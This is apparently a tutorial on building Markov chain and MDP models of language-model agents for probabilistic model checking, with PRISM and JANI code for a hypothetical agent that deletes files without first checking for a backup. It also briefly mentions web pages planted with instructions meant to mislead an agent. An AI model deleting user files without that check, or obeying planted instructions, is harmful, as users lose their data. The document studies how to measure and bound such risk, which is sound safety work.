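# Building abstract Markov models of agents and environments for probabilistic model checking

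## Markov chains, decision processes and the question a model checker answers

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely an event is in a mathematical model of a system. The user supplies a model, which sets out the situations the system can be in and the chances of moving from one to another, and a specification, which is a requirement such as "the system fails with probability below 1%". A program called a model checker explores the whole model and returns either whether it meets the specification or the probability itself. The algorithms date from the 1980s, and usable software followed much later. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker developed PRISM, one of the most widely used probabilistic model checkers, at the University of Birmingham. By 2005 they had applied it to more than 30 real-world protocols (*Quantitative analysis with the probabilistic model checker PRISM*, 2005). Storm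 is a later program of this kind.

The technique developed around communication protocols and hardware, whose designers know the rules that govern the system's behavior. Such rules are harder to write down for an agent, a program that chooses its own next action in pursuit of a task, especially when a large language model makes the choice.

A model of any system starts with its states. A state assigns a value to every variable the modeller has chosen to track, so within the model it is a complete description of the situation. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agents built on language models, a state covers such things as the progress of the task, the agent's memory and the history of its tool calls, and transitions between states correspond to the agent's actions. A transition probability is the chance that a system in one state will be in a particular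 other state one step later.

A Markov chain (discrete-time Markov chain, or DTMC) is the simplest model that uses these numbers. It has a set of states, a starting state, and for each state a fixed list of probabilities for the next one, adding up to 1. Because the list is fixed, the probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system reached it. This strong assumption is called the Markov property. A modeller who thinks the past matters has to include the relevant part of it in the state.

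A label names a set of states, for example "harm" for every state in which damage has occurred. The modeller decides which states have the label, and the specification refers to them only by that label.

### A file-deleting agent

Suppose an agent works on a task in a file system. At each working step, it finishes the task with probability 0.08, decides to delete a file with probability 0.02, and continues working with probability 0.90. It should check that a backup exists before deleting a file, but it skips this check with probability 0.05. An unchecked deletion counts as harm. After a checked deletion, the agent returns to work.

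Four states are enough for this. The last column of the table gives the result of the calculation that follows.

| State | Next state, with its probability | Chance of ever reaching harm from here |
|---|---|---|
| working | finished 0.08, deleting 0.02, working 0.90 | 1.23% |
| deleting | harmed 0.05, working 0.95 | 6.17% |
| finished | finished 1 | 0% |
| harmed | harmed 1 | 100% |

The label "harm" covers only the state "harmed". The specification is that the probability of ever reaching harm is at most 2%. In PRISM, the whole chain can be written in a few lines, and the specification is `P<=0.02 [ F "harm" ]`, where F stands for "eventually". F sets no time limit, so a run may take any number of steps to reach one of the two final states. The variant `F<=k` counts only harm within the first *k* steps.

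One unknown is enough to find the answer by hand. Let *p* be the probability that an agent now in the state "working" ever reaches harm. From "deleting", harm follows at once with probability 0.05, and with probability 0.95 the agent is back at work, where its chance of harm is again *p*. So the chance from "deleting" is 0.05 + 0.95*p*. From "working", the 8% of steps that finish the task contribute nothing, the 2% that lead to a deletion contribute 0.05 + 0.95*p*, and the 90% that change nothing contribute *p*:

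p = 0.02(0.05 + 0.95p) + 0.90p

Multiplying out gives p = 0.001 + 0.919p, so p = 0.001/0.081, or 1.23%. This is below 2%, so the specification holds.

Counting the expected deletions per run gives the same figure. The agent leaves the cycle of working and checked deletions with probability 0.08 + 0.001 = 0.081 per working step, so a run has 1/0.081, or about 12.3, working steps on average. One in fifty of these leads to a deletion, which makes about 0.247 deletions per run on average. One deletion in twenty goes unchecked, and 0.247 × 0.05 is again 0.0123. The risk per run is lower than the 5% risk per deletion because most runs contain no deletion.

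To compute the probability of reaching a state with a given label, a model checker sets up one equation for each state. States that carry the label have probability 1, and states that can never reach it have probability 0. For every other state, the probability is the average of its successors' probabilities, weighted by the transition probabilities. For a Markov chain, these equations form a linear system.

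Model checkers can solve small systems exactly but usually approximate the solutions of large ones. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, describes the common method, value iteration. It starts every undecided state at 0, then repeatedly recomputes each state's value from those of its successors until the values barely change. On the paper's test machine, it handled a model with 1.87 million states in under 17 seconds.

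How small a change counts as "barely" affects the accuracy of the result. In one of their worked examples, the iteration stops at 0.74849 where the true value is 0.75, and they stress that the stopping rule does not guarantee how close the result is to the true value. For the file-deleting agent, a loose threshold gives a poor estimate. If the iteration stops as soon as no value changes by more than 0.001, it stops by the third round and estimates at most 0.19% for "working". With the threshold of 0.000001 that Forejt and colleagues used in their timing tests, the error falls to about 0.00001, which is too small to matter here.

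Someone who simulated the chain 100 times would have about a 29% chance of seeing no harm, and could then easily conclude that there was no risk. The 2005 paper on PRISM makes the general argument that a checker returns exact quantities because it covers every possible execution, but is limited by state explosion. Each variable the modeller adds multiplies the number of states. Simulation scales better but returns estimates. It also cannot be used where the model contains a choice without a probability, because a simulator needs a probability to sample from.

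### Probability or open choice

Each probability in the table is a claim that something happens at a steady rate. Before choosing any numbers, the modeller decides where such a claim is justified. The modeller represents randomness with a known rate as a probability. Time-outs are an easy case if a tool's logs show the same share of them month after month. If nobody can put a rate on a choice, the modeller leaves it open, without probabilities, which is called nondeterminism.

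According to Forejt and colleagues, a model usually leaves a choice nondeterministic when the system interacts with something whose behaviour is unknown, when its components run concurrently in no fixed order, or when part of it is too poorly understood or too complicated to model in detail. An attacker's choices should also be modelled as nondeterministic, even where past data exist. If 1 web page in 1,000 has so far contained instructions meant to mislead the agent, that share is no guide to next month, because the attacker controls it.

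A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state one or more actions are available, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) separate the agent, which picks the action, from the environment, which determines where the action leads. For example, moving right on a slippery floor may lead to the intended tile with probability 0.8 and to a neighbouring one otherwise.

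The same system can be modelled as a Markov chain or as an MDP. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker do both for a robot on a grid of six squares. In the Markov chain the robot moves at random, and from its first square it goes south with probability 0.4, east with 0.35, diagonally with 0.05, or stays put with 0.2. In the MDP the direction is an open choice, and only the effect of obstacles on the chosen move is random. The MDP therefore covers every way of steering the robot on that grid, including the worst, rather than one particular robot's behaviour.

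An MDP has a single probability of harm only under a given scheduler, a rule that resolves every open choice (also called a policy, strategy or adversary). Fixing a scheduler reduces the MDP to a Markov chain. The checker reports the largest and smallest probabilities over all schedulers, which PRISM users request as `Pmax=?` and `Pmin=?`. A specification with an upper limit holds only if it holds under every scheduler, so the maximum determines whether the 2% limit is met.

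There are infinitely many schedulers, since a scheduler may use the whole history and may choose actions at random. But for the probability of ever reaching a given label, Forejt and colleagues note that some scheduler without memory or randomness always attains the maximum, and another the minimum. The checker therefore still needs only one equation per state, with the largest (or smallest) value over the available actions in place of the plain average. When the number of steps is limited, a scheduler can need memory to attain the optimum. In one square of the robot's grid, the best direction depends on how many moves are left, so a scheduler that looks only at the square cannot attain it.

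If nobody trusts the 0.05 probability in the model of the file-deleting agent, the modeller can leave the backup check as an open choice between "check" and "skip". Only two schedulers then matter. If the scheduler always checks, harm never occurs. If it always skips, every deletion is harmful, so p = 0.02 + 0.90p, which gives p = 20%. The probability of harm is now between 0% and 20% instead of 1.23%, and the specification fails.

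Leaving more choices to the scheduler can widen the range of results. Suppose each check is again missed with probability 0.05, but the scheduler decides at each working step whether the agent finishes, deletes files or keeps working. The worst scheduler has the agent delete files forever, so the probability p that a check is eventually missed satisfies p = 0.05 + 0.95p, which gives p = 1. The best scheduler has the agent finish at once, with no harm. The resulting range for the probability of harm, 0% to 100%, is correct but uninformative.

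Neither a probability nor an open choice is a safe default. A probability gives a precise answer, but that answer is wrong if the rate is wrong. An open choice cannot understate the risk from that choice, but it allows schedulers that resemble no real agent, so a modeller who leaves every choice open will reject sound agents. When a rate is uncertain but not wholly unknown, the model needs ranges in place of single numbers. As a rough rule, it makes sense to leave a choice open where somebody might push it towards the worst case, and to estimate a rate where nothing pushes the variation that way. By this rule, the backup check in the example gets a probability only if nothing the agent reads can persuade it to skip the check.

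A maximum of 20% and a minimum of 0% mean that the harm comes from the agent's choices and not from the environment, since some way of acting avoids it entirely. If the minimum were above 2%, no agent could meet the specification in that environment.

### From the model to the agent

The 1.23% and the verdict based on it are correct for a chain with those four states and those probabilities, but the checker analyzed only the chain. The real agent may skip the check more often at the end of a long session, which the single state "working" cannot represent, or it may destroy a file by overwriting it, for which the chain has no state. The checker would return 1.23% in either case. Anyone who wants to rely on the figure therefore needs to know what must be true of the model for 1.23% to hold, even roughly, for the real agent.

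Researchers who use these tools are aware of the gap between a model and the real system. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses Storm to compute exact results for treatment rules learned by a neural network, but cautions that policies verified on its MDP may not carry over to real clinical settings. Exact calculation does not close that gap, and how the modeller obtained the model matters much more.

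There are four main ways to obtain such a model. A modeller can write it by hand, in a language such as PRISM's, from what is known of the agent's code, instructions and past behaviour. The modeller can also build it from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) counts transitions between coarse states, so that 31 moves out of 184 in a household agent's record give a probability of 16.85%. A third way is to model only the environment and query the agent for its action in each state it reaches. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this with language models, building on the tool for trained neural networks introduced in *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022). Finally, the modeller can keep unknown probabilities as ranges and have the checker compute with the least favourable values in them. *Robust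 Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys this approach on the ground that requiring exact probabilities is often prohibitive in practice.

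## Writing the model by hand in PRISM and JANI

A modeller can write a model by hand before the agent has ever run, so the model can include behaviour that nobody has observed. The chain for the file-deleting agent, for example, has no state for destroying a file by overwriting it. If the agent has never done this in the recorded runs, a model estimated only from those runs gives it probability zero. A modeller can add the event and calculate how often it would have to happen to change the verdict. Suppose the agent overwrites a file with probability *q* at each working step, every overwriting counts as harm, and *q* is subtracted from the 0.90 probability of continuing to work. The probability of harm is then (0.001 + q)/(0.081 + q). It exceeds the 2% limit when *q* is above about 0.00063, or once in roughly 1,580 working steps. At that rate, 100 recorded runs would contain no overwriting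 about 46% of the time, so a log of that size with no overwriting is weak evidence that the specification holds.

Every assumption is also written in the model, where a critic can find it. Someone who believes that the agent skips the backup check 10% of the time rather than 5% can change one number. The result then rises from 1.23% to 2.44%, and the model no longer meets the specification. If nobody can justify a number, the modeller can leave the choice open.

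Writing by hand does not supply the numbers themselves. The 5% still has to come from logs, from tests or from somebody's judgement.

### Choosing the variables

The modeller works backwards from the specification, first listing the facts that appear in it. Here the only one is whether the agent has lost a file through an unchecked deletion. The modeller then adds the facts that change the probability of that loss, namely whether the agent is about to delete something and whether it has checked for a backup. Both depend on whether the agent is still working, since a finished agent deletes nothing. The modeller stops when no further fact would change any of the probabilities. This model leaves out file names and the wording of the task because the modeller assumes that neither affects the 0.02 or the 0.05, and a critic may dispute that assumption too.

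Each fact then needs a finite range. A variable in PRISM is either an integer between two stated limits or a Boolean. PRISM also accepts integers without limits for methods that do not explore the whole model, such as simulation. According to the manual, one of PRISM's exact engines accepts them too if the model can reach only finitely many states.

Deciding whether to include a count takes the most thought. The model leaves out the number of files in the folder, because a variable for it would multiply the states and make almost no difference for a folder of ordinary size. The number does affect the probability of harm, since a checked deletion leaves one file fewer to lose. But the probability is 1.00% with one file and 1.19% with two, and with three it already rounds to the 1.23% of the unlimited case.

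Finally, the modeller separates the agent from its environment by asking what can change each variable. For example, the agent's conduct determines whether it has checked for a backup, while the file system, which is part of the environment, determines whether a file still exists. PRISM enforces this split because a module can read every variable in the model but can write only to its own. The split also lets someone replace the agent later without changing the environment.

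| Fact | Variable | Range | Module that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent is doing | `s` | 0 to 3 | agent |
| Whether it has checked for a backup | `checked` | true or false | agent |
| Whether a file is lost | `lost` | true or false | files |

### The file-deleting agent in PRISM

The full model has two modules, which meet at the action `delete`.

```
dtmc

const double p_finish = 0.08;   // finishes the task at this working step
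const double p_delete = 0.02;   // decides to delete a file
const double p_skip   = 0.05;   // skips the backup check

formula ended = (s=3) | lost;

module agent
  s       : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 working, 1 deleting,
                             // 2 ready to delete, 3 finished
  checked : bool init false;

  [step]   s=0 & !lost -> p_finish:(s'=3) + p_delete:(s'=1)
                          + 1-p_finish-p_delete:(s'=0);
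  [check]  s=1 -> 1-p_skip:(s'=2)&(checked'=true)
                  + p_skip:(s'=2)&(checked'=false);
  [delete] s=2 -> (s'=0)&(checked'=false);
  [stop]   ended -> true;
endmodule

module files
  lost : bool init false;

  [delete] checked  -> true;
  [delete] !checked -> (lost'=true);
endmodule

label "harm" = lost;

rewards "deletions"
  [delete] true : 1;
endrewards
```

The keyword `dtmc` declares a Markov chain. The three `const` lines name the probabilities, so each number appears in only one place. A modeller can also leave a constant without a value and supply it when running the checker, or have PRISM repeat the check over a range of values. Doing this for `p_skip` would show that the probability of harm crosses 2% when the agent skips about 8.2% of its checks.

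A module starts with its variables. The line `s : [0..3] init 0` declares an integer that can take values from 0 to 3 and starts at 0. PRISM attaches no meaning to the four values, so the modeller has to explain them in a comment after `//`.

The lines with arrows are guarded commands. Each has an action name in square brackets, then a guard (the condition for taking the step), then an arrow followed by the possible updates and their probabilities. The `step` command applies when `s` is 0 and no file is lost. It sets `s` to 3 with probability 0.08 and to 1 with probability 0.02, and otherwise leaves it at 0. The exclamation mark means "not", and the prime in `s'` marks the new value of the variable. The probabilities in each command must add up to 1, or PRISM reports an error.

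An update can change several variables, with the assignments joined by `&`, and leaves all other variables unchanged. The update `true` changes nothing. All assignments in an update happen at once and use the old values. For example, in a state where `x` is 0, `(x'=1)&(y'=x)` sets `y` to 0, not 1.

The agent's `delete` command also resets `checked` to false. Without the reset, the model would contain two copies of the working state that behave identically, one for agents whose last deletion followed a check and one for all others.

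The `stop` command gives the finished state a self-loop, so the model stays there when a run is over. Without it, no command would have a true guard in that state, which PRISM calls a deadlock. By default, PRISM adds the missing loop and prints a warning, so the answer here would be the same. With the loop written out, any deadlock warning points to a stop that the modeller did not intend.

Label names go in quotation marks, and guards cannot refer to labels. A formula is a shorthand that can appear anywhere an expression can. `ended` is a formula because both the `stop` command and one of the specifications below use it. Rewards attach numbers to states or steps and can represent costs as well as gains. The reward structure "deletions" adds 1 whenever the action `delete` happens.

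The specifications usually go in a separate file:

```
P<=0.02 [ F "harm" ];
P=? [ F "harm" ];
R{"deletions"}=? [ F ended ];
```

For the first line, PRISM checks whether the specification holds. For the second and third, it computes the probability of harm and the average number of deletions until the run ends. The results are true, 1.23% and 0.247, matching the hand calculation. The command `prism agent.prism agent.props` checks all three. The modeller can also step through individual runs in PRISM's graphical interface, which helps with debugging and sanity checks, as Hinton, Kwiatkowska and colleagues note in *PRISM* (2006).

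The three variables allow 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of values, and the model can reach six of them. The table in the previous section had only four states because it had a single "deleting" state. That state is now three, in which the agent has decided to delete, is ready to delete after a check, or is ready to delete without one. The extra step doesn't change the probability of ever reaching harm, but each deletion now takes three steps instead of two, which can change the result for a specification with a limit on the number of steps, such as `F<=20`.

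### How PRISM joins modules

The extra step follows from how PRISM combines modules. All modules that have commands labelled with the same action synchronise on it. They take the step together, and only in states where each has a command for that action with a true guard. If one module has no such command, the action cannot happen in that state.

In the example, `step`, `check` and `stop` appear only in the agent module, so the agent performs them alone and the files stay as they are. The action `delete` appears in both modules. It can happen only when `s` is 2, and then exactly one of the two `delete` commands in the files module has a true guard. If the modeller forgot the command for `!checked`, the files module would block every unchecked deletion, and the computed probability of harm would be zero.

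When modules synchronise on a shared action, PRISM multiplies the probabilities of their updates. An example from PRISM's *Composition and synchronisation* has two modules that each try to move from 0 to 1, one succeeding with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8. Both succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, only the first with 0.18, only the second with 0.08, and neither with 0.02.

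Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two random outcomes are independent. Suppose a modeller drops `check` to save a step and lets both modules draw at random during `delete`, so that the agent skips the check with probability 0.05 and the files module loses the file with probability 0.05. The overall probability of harm is still right, but harm no longer depends on whether the agent skipped the check. In 4.75% of deletions the agent skips the check and loses nothing, in another 4.75% it loses the file despite checking, and in only 0.25% it skips the check and loses the file. The files module's update cannot depend on a draw the agent makes in the same step, because updates use the old values of all variables. The agent therefore has to make its draw one step earlier and store the result in `checked`.

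An action that belongs to only one module can compete with the actions of other modules. Suppose a third module represents a backup service that can always take its own action `backup`. In a Markov chain, PRISM gives each possible command the same probability, so the service would take half of all steps. In an MDP, the scheduler decides which module moves. It could choose the service forever, so that the agent never acts and the minimum probability of harm falls to zero. Neither result reflects the agent's behaviour. PRISM's documentation therefore notes that Markov chains with several modules usually synchronise fully, which removes the choice between modules.

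A second agent needs little extra code, because PRISM can copy a module under new names:

```
module agent2 = agent [ s=s2, checked=checked2, step=step2,
                        check=check2, delete=delete2,
                        stop=stop2 ] endmodule
```

The copy needs its own variables and action names. If the agents shared action names, they would have to take every action together, and a deletion would require both to be ready at the same moment. PRISM expands the formula `ended` before renaming, so the copy correctly gets `s2=3`. The files module needs two more commands for `delete2`, with guards that refer to `checked2`. The model should be an MDP because the two agents move independently and the order in which they act is unknown. The number of possible combinations of values rises from 16 to 128, an early sign of state explosion.

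When the default rule does not fit, for instance when several clients share one server but each should synchronise with it separately, a `system ... endsystem` block at the end of the file specifies which modules synchronise on which actions.

### Leaving the choice of file open

So far the model treats all files alike. Suppose that the folder holds project files, which the user needs, and scratch files, which the agent created itself and whose loss harms nobody. The modeller does not know which kind the agent will pick. Three changes turn the Markov chain into an MDP with that choice left open. The first line of the file becomes `mdp`, and two action names replace `delete` in both modules:

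```
// in module agent
[del_project] s=2 -> (s'=0)&(checked'=false);
[del_scratch] s=2 -> (s'=0)&(checked'=false);

// in module files
[del_project] checked  -> true;
[del_project] !checked -> (lost'=true);
[del_scratch] true     -> true;
```

Both commands in the agent module have the guard `s=2`. In a PRISM MDP, overlapping guards express an open choice, so the scheduler can choose any command whose guard is true. The rewards also need a line for each of the two new names, since a reward for `delete` would no longer count anything.

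The query `Pmax=? [ F "harm" ]` now gives 1.23%, and `Pmin=?` gives 0%. The scheduler that maximizes the probability of harm always picks a project file, and the one that minimizes it always picks a scratch file. Since the maximum is below 2%, the specification holds whichever file the agent picks. The maximum equals the answer from the Markov chain because the chain treated every file as worth keeping, an assumption that its table did not show.

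If the first line of the file still read `dtmc`, PRISM would choose between the two commands with equal probability and report 0.62% instead of a range. That figure is justified only for an agent that deletes both kinds equally often. An older edition of the PRISM manual describes a warning for such choices within a module of a Markov chain, since they often result from a mistake.

In this code the scheduler picks the file after the agent has either checked or skipped the check, so the pick can depend on which happened. For example, the scheduler could pick scratch files after a check and project files only when the agent skipped it. That does not raise the maximum here, because a checked deletion never causes harm. In other models it can, so the modeller should put nondeterministic choices and random draws in the order in which they occur in the real system.

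### The same model in JANI

PRISM's language suits people who write models, but for a long time most verification tools had their own input languages. In *JANI* (2017), Budde, Dehnert and colleagues proposed a common format so that tools could exchange models. A JANI file is written in JSON, a plain-text format of nested names and values that almost any programming language can read. Budde and colleagues expected programs to generate these files from more readable languages, rather than users to write them by hand.

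A JANI model consists of automata that run side by side, as the modules do in PRISM. An automaton has locations, which are its named situations, and edges, which lead from one location to others. Each edge can have an action, a guard and several destinations with probabilities. PRISM has no locations, and a modeller has to represent them with a variable such as `s`. In the JANI version, the agent's four locations are called "working", "deleting", "ready" and "finished", and `s` disappears. The main parts of the file for the original Markov chain look like this, with dots where similar entries follow:

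```
{ "jani-version": 1, "name": "file-deleting agent", "type": "dtmc",
  "variables": [
    {"name": "checked", "type": "bool", "initial-value": false},
    {"name": "lost",    "type": "bool", "initial-value": false} ],
  "automata": [
    { "name": "agent",
      "locations": [ {"name": "working"}, {"name": "deleting"},
                     {"name": "ready"},   {"name": "finished"} ],
      "initial-locations": ["working"],
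      "edges": [
        { "location": "deleting", "action": "check",
          "destinations": [
            { "location": "ready", "probability": {"exp": 0.95},
              "assignments": [ {"ref": "checked", "value": true} ] },
            { "location": "ready", "probability": {"exp": 0.05},
              "assignments": [ {"ref": "checked", "value": false} ] } ] },
        { "location": "ready", "action": "delete",
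          "destinations": [
            { "location": "working",
              "assignments": [ {"ref": "checked", "value": false} ] } ] },
        ... ] },
    { "name": "files",
      "locations": [ {"name": "folder"} ],
      "initial-locations": ["folder"],
      "edges": [
        { "location": "folder", "action": "delete",
          "guard": {"exp": {"op": "¬", "exp": "checked"}},
          "destinations": [
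            { "location": "folder",
              "assignments": [ {"ref": "lost", "value": true} ] } ] },
        ... ] } ],
  "system": {
    "elements": [ {"automaton": "agent"}, {"automaton": "files"} ],
    "syncs": [
      {"synchronise": ["delete", "delete"], "result": "delete"},
      {"synchronise": ["check", null],      "result": "check"},
      ... ] } }
```

PRISM writes the guard "not checked" as the text `!checked`, while JANI stores it as a tree, with the operator in one field and its operand in another. This makes JANI files tedious for people but easy for programs, because a tool doesn't need to parse expressions from text. Budde and colleagues kept the core specification to five pages, also to make JANI easy for tools to support.

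The entries under "syncs" are synchronisation vectors. Each vector lists one action for every automaton, in the order of "elements", with `null` for an automaton that takes no part. The vector for `delete` joins both automata, and the vector for `check` lets the agent act alone. PRISM derives the same synchronisation from matching action names. Explicit vectors can also express other patterns. Budde and colleagues use six vectors to let any two of three automata exchange a message while the third takes no part, one for each ordered pair of sender and receiver. A broadcast from any automaton to the other two needs only one vector per sender, provided the receivers are always ready.

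JANI also lifts a restriction that required an extra step in the PRISM model. In PRISM, a command that synchronises with another module cannot write to a variable that the modules share. JANI allows this, and it lets the modeller number the assignments so that they happen in order within one step. It also has transient variables, which the tool resets before and after each step, so they add no states. The agent's `delete` edge could therefore draw the outcome of the check and write it to a transient variable, which the files automaton could read later in the same step to record the loss. The model would then need neither the `check` step nor the stored variable `checked`, and would return to the four states of the original table.

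Two copies of the same automaton cannot take part in one synchronisation if both send their values through one shared variable. Momba's *Value Passing* points out this drawback and proposes a JANI extension that gives actions parameters.

### Moving a model between tools

In 2017 four tools could read JANI directly: Storm, the Modest Toolset, IscasMC and FIG, a simulator for rare events. PRISM's engines could check JANI models only after IscasMC had translated them into PRISM's language. Storm's documentation lists support for MDPs and for discrete-time and continuous-time Markov chains in JANI, and for almost the full PRISM language. A modeller who uses only PRISM and Storm may therefore never need JANI. It is useful when a tool accepts no other input language, or when a program generates the model.

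Storm comes with a converter for existing PRISM models, and the website of the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of models, gives the command. For the file-deleting agent it would be:

```
storm-conv --prism agent.prism --prop agent.props --tojani agent.jani
```

The conversion has little effect on speed. Budde and colleagues timed Storm on the PRISM and JANI versions of four benchmark models. Building the model from the JANI file took 5% to 10% longer with Storm's explicit engine, and between 5% less and 3% more time with its symbolic engine.

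Momba is a Python library for JANI models. Its function `load_model` turns a JANI file into a network of automata that Python code can manipulate, and `dump_model` writes the network back to a file, as Momba's *JANI Models* shows. Working in Python is useful for models with many similar parts. If an agent has 30 tools, each with its own failure rate, a short loop over a table of rates can create 30 automata, so the modeller doesn't have to copy and adjust 30 blocks of code in a text editor. Momba supports the whole JANI core and several extensions, including arrays and functions.

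Other programs generate JANI from descriptions that engineers already have. For example, the tool AS2FM converts a system of several state machines that exchange events, written in the XML format SCXML, into a single JANI file, according to CONVINCE's *SCXML to JANI Conversion*. If an agent's surrounding software, such as its permission system or retry logic, exists as state machines, engineers don't have to write that part of the model again, but the language model inside the agent has no such description.

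PRISM and JANI files describe a model compactly, and the checker has to build the states from that description each time. A newer format, UMB, stores the built model, with every state, choice, probability and label. pmc-tools' *The Unified Model Binary Format* presents it as a supplement to PRISM and JANI. Version 4.11 of PRISM, from October 2026, imports and exports UMB files faster and with less memory than earlier versions. A UMB file contains no guards or named constants, so a reader cannot check the model's assumptions from it and has to review the PRISM source instead.

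### Published models to learn from

Reading finished models is a good way to learn to write them. *The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set* (Hartmanns, Klauck and colleagues, 2019) contains 72 models, including 25 MDPs and 9 discrete-time Markov chains, each available in both JANI and its original modelling language. Twenty-four come from an earlier PRISM collection and ten from international planning competitions. Almost all have parameters that vary the difficulty, and some of the suggested settings produce more than ten million states.

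The collection also contains reference results for the suggested settings. A newcomer can run a published model and compare the answer with the stored one to check that the tools work before using them on a new model. A useful next exercise is to change a guard or a probability and predict how the answer will change.

The 16 examples from planning, scheduling and operations management are probably the closest to models of agents, because they involve deciding what to do next under uncertainty. The other main groups are communication protocols, randomised algorithms, reliability, biology and security. None of the groups covers software agents built on language models, which hardly existed in 2019, so the collection has no examples of a component whose decisions depend on free text. It can still show how to divide a system into modules or keep a counter within limits.

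### A decision rule that nobody can write down

That gap is the main objection to writing models by hand. For a communication protocol, the modeller can read the rules in the standard and copy them into guarded commands. Whether a language model deletes a file depends on its entire input and billions of learned weights, and nobody can write that rule as a list of guards. The 0.02 and 0.05 in the code look like the other lines of the model, but they summarise past behaviour or are somebody's guess, so a critic who disputes them has no written rule to check them against.

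An open choice can stand in for the rule that nobody knows. The modeller replaces the agent's `step` command with three commands, one each for finishing, continuing and deleting:

```
[finish]   s=0 & !lost -> (s'=3);
[continue] s=0 & !lost -> true;
[remove]   s=0 & !lost -> (s'=1);
```

The scheduler now makes the language model's decisions. The maximum covers every possible decision rule, so the bound also holds for later versions of the language model. As before, the backup check's `p_skip` may remain a probability only if nothing the agent reads can change it.

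The resulting bound is loose, with a maximum of 100%, as in the earlier calculation. The modeller can lower it without knowing more about the agent, by adding limits that ordinary software enforces. If the file system permits only *n* deletions per run, the code needs a variable for the remaining deletions and a condition in the guard of `remove`. The maximum becomes 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one deletion, 14.3% for three and 40.1% for ten. All three are above the limit of 2%, and if the check is also an open choice, the maximum is 100% even with a single permitted deletion.

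In a stricter environment, where the file system itself refuses every deletion without a backup check, the second command in the files module becomes `[delete] !checked -> true`, and the maximum is 0% for every agent. This is the best use of a model with open choices, because the result depends only on software whose rules a modeller can read and copy, not on the language model's decision rule.

Without such a safeguard, the open-choice model gives the same 100% for a careful agent and a reckless one. To tell them apart, the modeller needs evidence about how each agent behaves.

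## Learning the model from recorded runs of the agent

A language-model agent leaves such evidence whenever it works. Nobody can write down its decision rule, but the software around it can log every tool call, which is a request by the language model for a program to do something, such as read or delete a file. From the logs, a modeller can count how often the agent deleted a file and how often it had checked for a backup first, and use these counts in place of the guesses in a hand-written model. Because this method uses only what the agent did, it requires no access to the language model's weights and works just as well for an agent run by ordinary code.

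The counts come from one version of the agent on one mix of tasks. If the operator switches to another language model or rewrites the instructions, the old log may no longer apply.

Few researchers have tried this on language-model agents. Of the 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, only one, ProbGuard, uses Markov chains or MDPs. Three members of the survey team repeated the search in September 2026 and agreed on ten earlier studies that the original search had missed, including AgentGuard, which also learns its model from an agent's runs.

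### From a log to a Markov chain

Suppose the operator of the file-deleting agent has logs of 81 complete runs. An entry might show that the agent read `notes.txt` or deleted `old.csv`, along with the result. The modeller needs a rule that assigns each entry to one of the four states in the original table. Reading and writing count as "working", and a call to delete a file counts as "deleting". Harm is harder to detect because a skipped check leaves no entry. For each deletion, the rule has to search earlier entries in the run for a backup query about the same file and record harm if there is none. If the rule accepted a query about any file, it would miss some unchecked deletions, and the model would understate the risk without any error message.

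Once every run is a sequence of states, a program counts how often each state followed each other state:

| From | To finished | To deleting | To working | To harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 80 | 20 | 900 | 0 | 1,000 |
| deleting | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90 for "working" and 0.95 and 0.05 for "deleting". These are the same probabilities as in the hand-written chain, so the checker again returns 1.23%.

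One of the 81 runs ended in harm, which is also 1.23%. A chain estimated from plain counts of complete runs always reproduces the recorded share of harmed runs, whatever states the modeller chose. This is because runs in the log leave each state as often as they enter it, so the average number of visits per run also solves the chain's equations for expected visits. Finding the share of recorded runs that ended in harm therefore doesn't require a model checker.

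The modeller can use the chain to calculate quantities that the log does not give directly. One is the risk partway through a run, which is 6.17% when the agent is about to delete a file, so a monitor can step in at that point. The modeller can also change one part of the chain and recompute the rest. For example, the operator could test the agent on 300 deletions in a copy of the file system and replace the 5% with the result, without repeating whole runs.

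The alternative, statistical model checking, estimates a probability from sampled runs without building a model. Mao et al., in *Learning Deterministic Probabilistic Automata from a Model Checking Perspective*, compare the two approaches and prove that, for systems that a model of this kind can represent, the probabilities computed from a learned model converge to the true ones as the data grow.

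### Four ways to make the states

Counting and dividing are routine, and most of the difficulty lies in turning log entries into states. In the example, a person wrote the rule for this. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) translated an agent's raw input and output into formal events, learned an MDP from them while the agent ran, and model checked it. Here too, developers had to write the translation by hand, and they had to revise it whenever the agent or its tools changed. Four other systems automate more of this work, each in a different way.

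**Predicates from the specification.** ProbGuard defines its states using predicates, statements about the situation that are either true or false, taken from the requirement. One example from Wang and Wei is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The three predicates are that the stove is on, that the agent is in the kitchen, and that its absence has reached the time limit. Each combination of true and false values is a state, so there are at most eight states, and domain experts remove the combinations that cannot occur.

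If a requirement sets a deadline, the model also needs a countdown. For example, if a car must move off within 100 time steps of a green light, the counter needs 103 values: one for each number of steps left from 100 to 0, one for "no deadline running" and one for "deadline missed".

With this method, the model always has a state for the harm in question and the number of states stays small, but the model omits facts that affect the risk and are not in the specification. In the kitchen example, the agent leaves because somebody gives it a second errand, and none of the three predicates records the errand.

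TraceToChain, the pipeline in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), forms its states by clustering similar steps, without using a specification. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. Each step starts in its own group, and the pipeline repeatedly joins the two groups that differ least. It chooses how many groups to keep using a standard score for how well they separate. It also adds two states for success and failure at the end of a run, and tests whether the result satisfies the Markov property.

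Steps in the same cluster look alike but can carry very different risks. For example, a deletion after a backup check and a deletion without one are calls to the same tool with the same result, so they end up in the same cluster unless a feature records the check.

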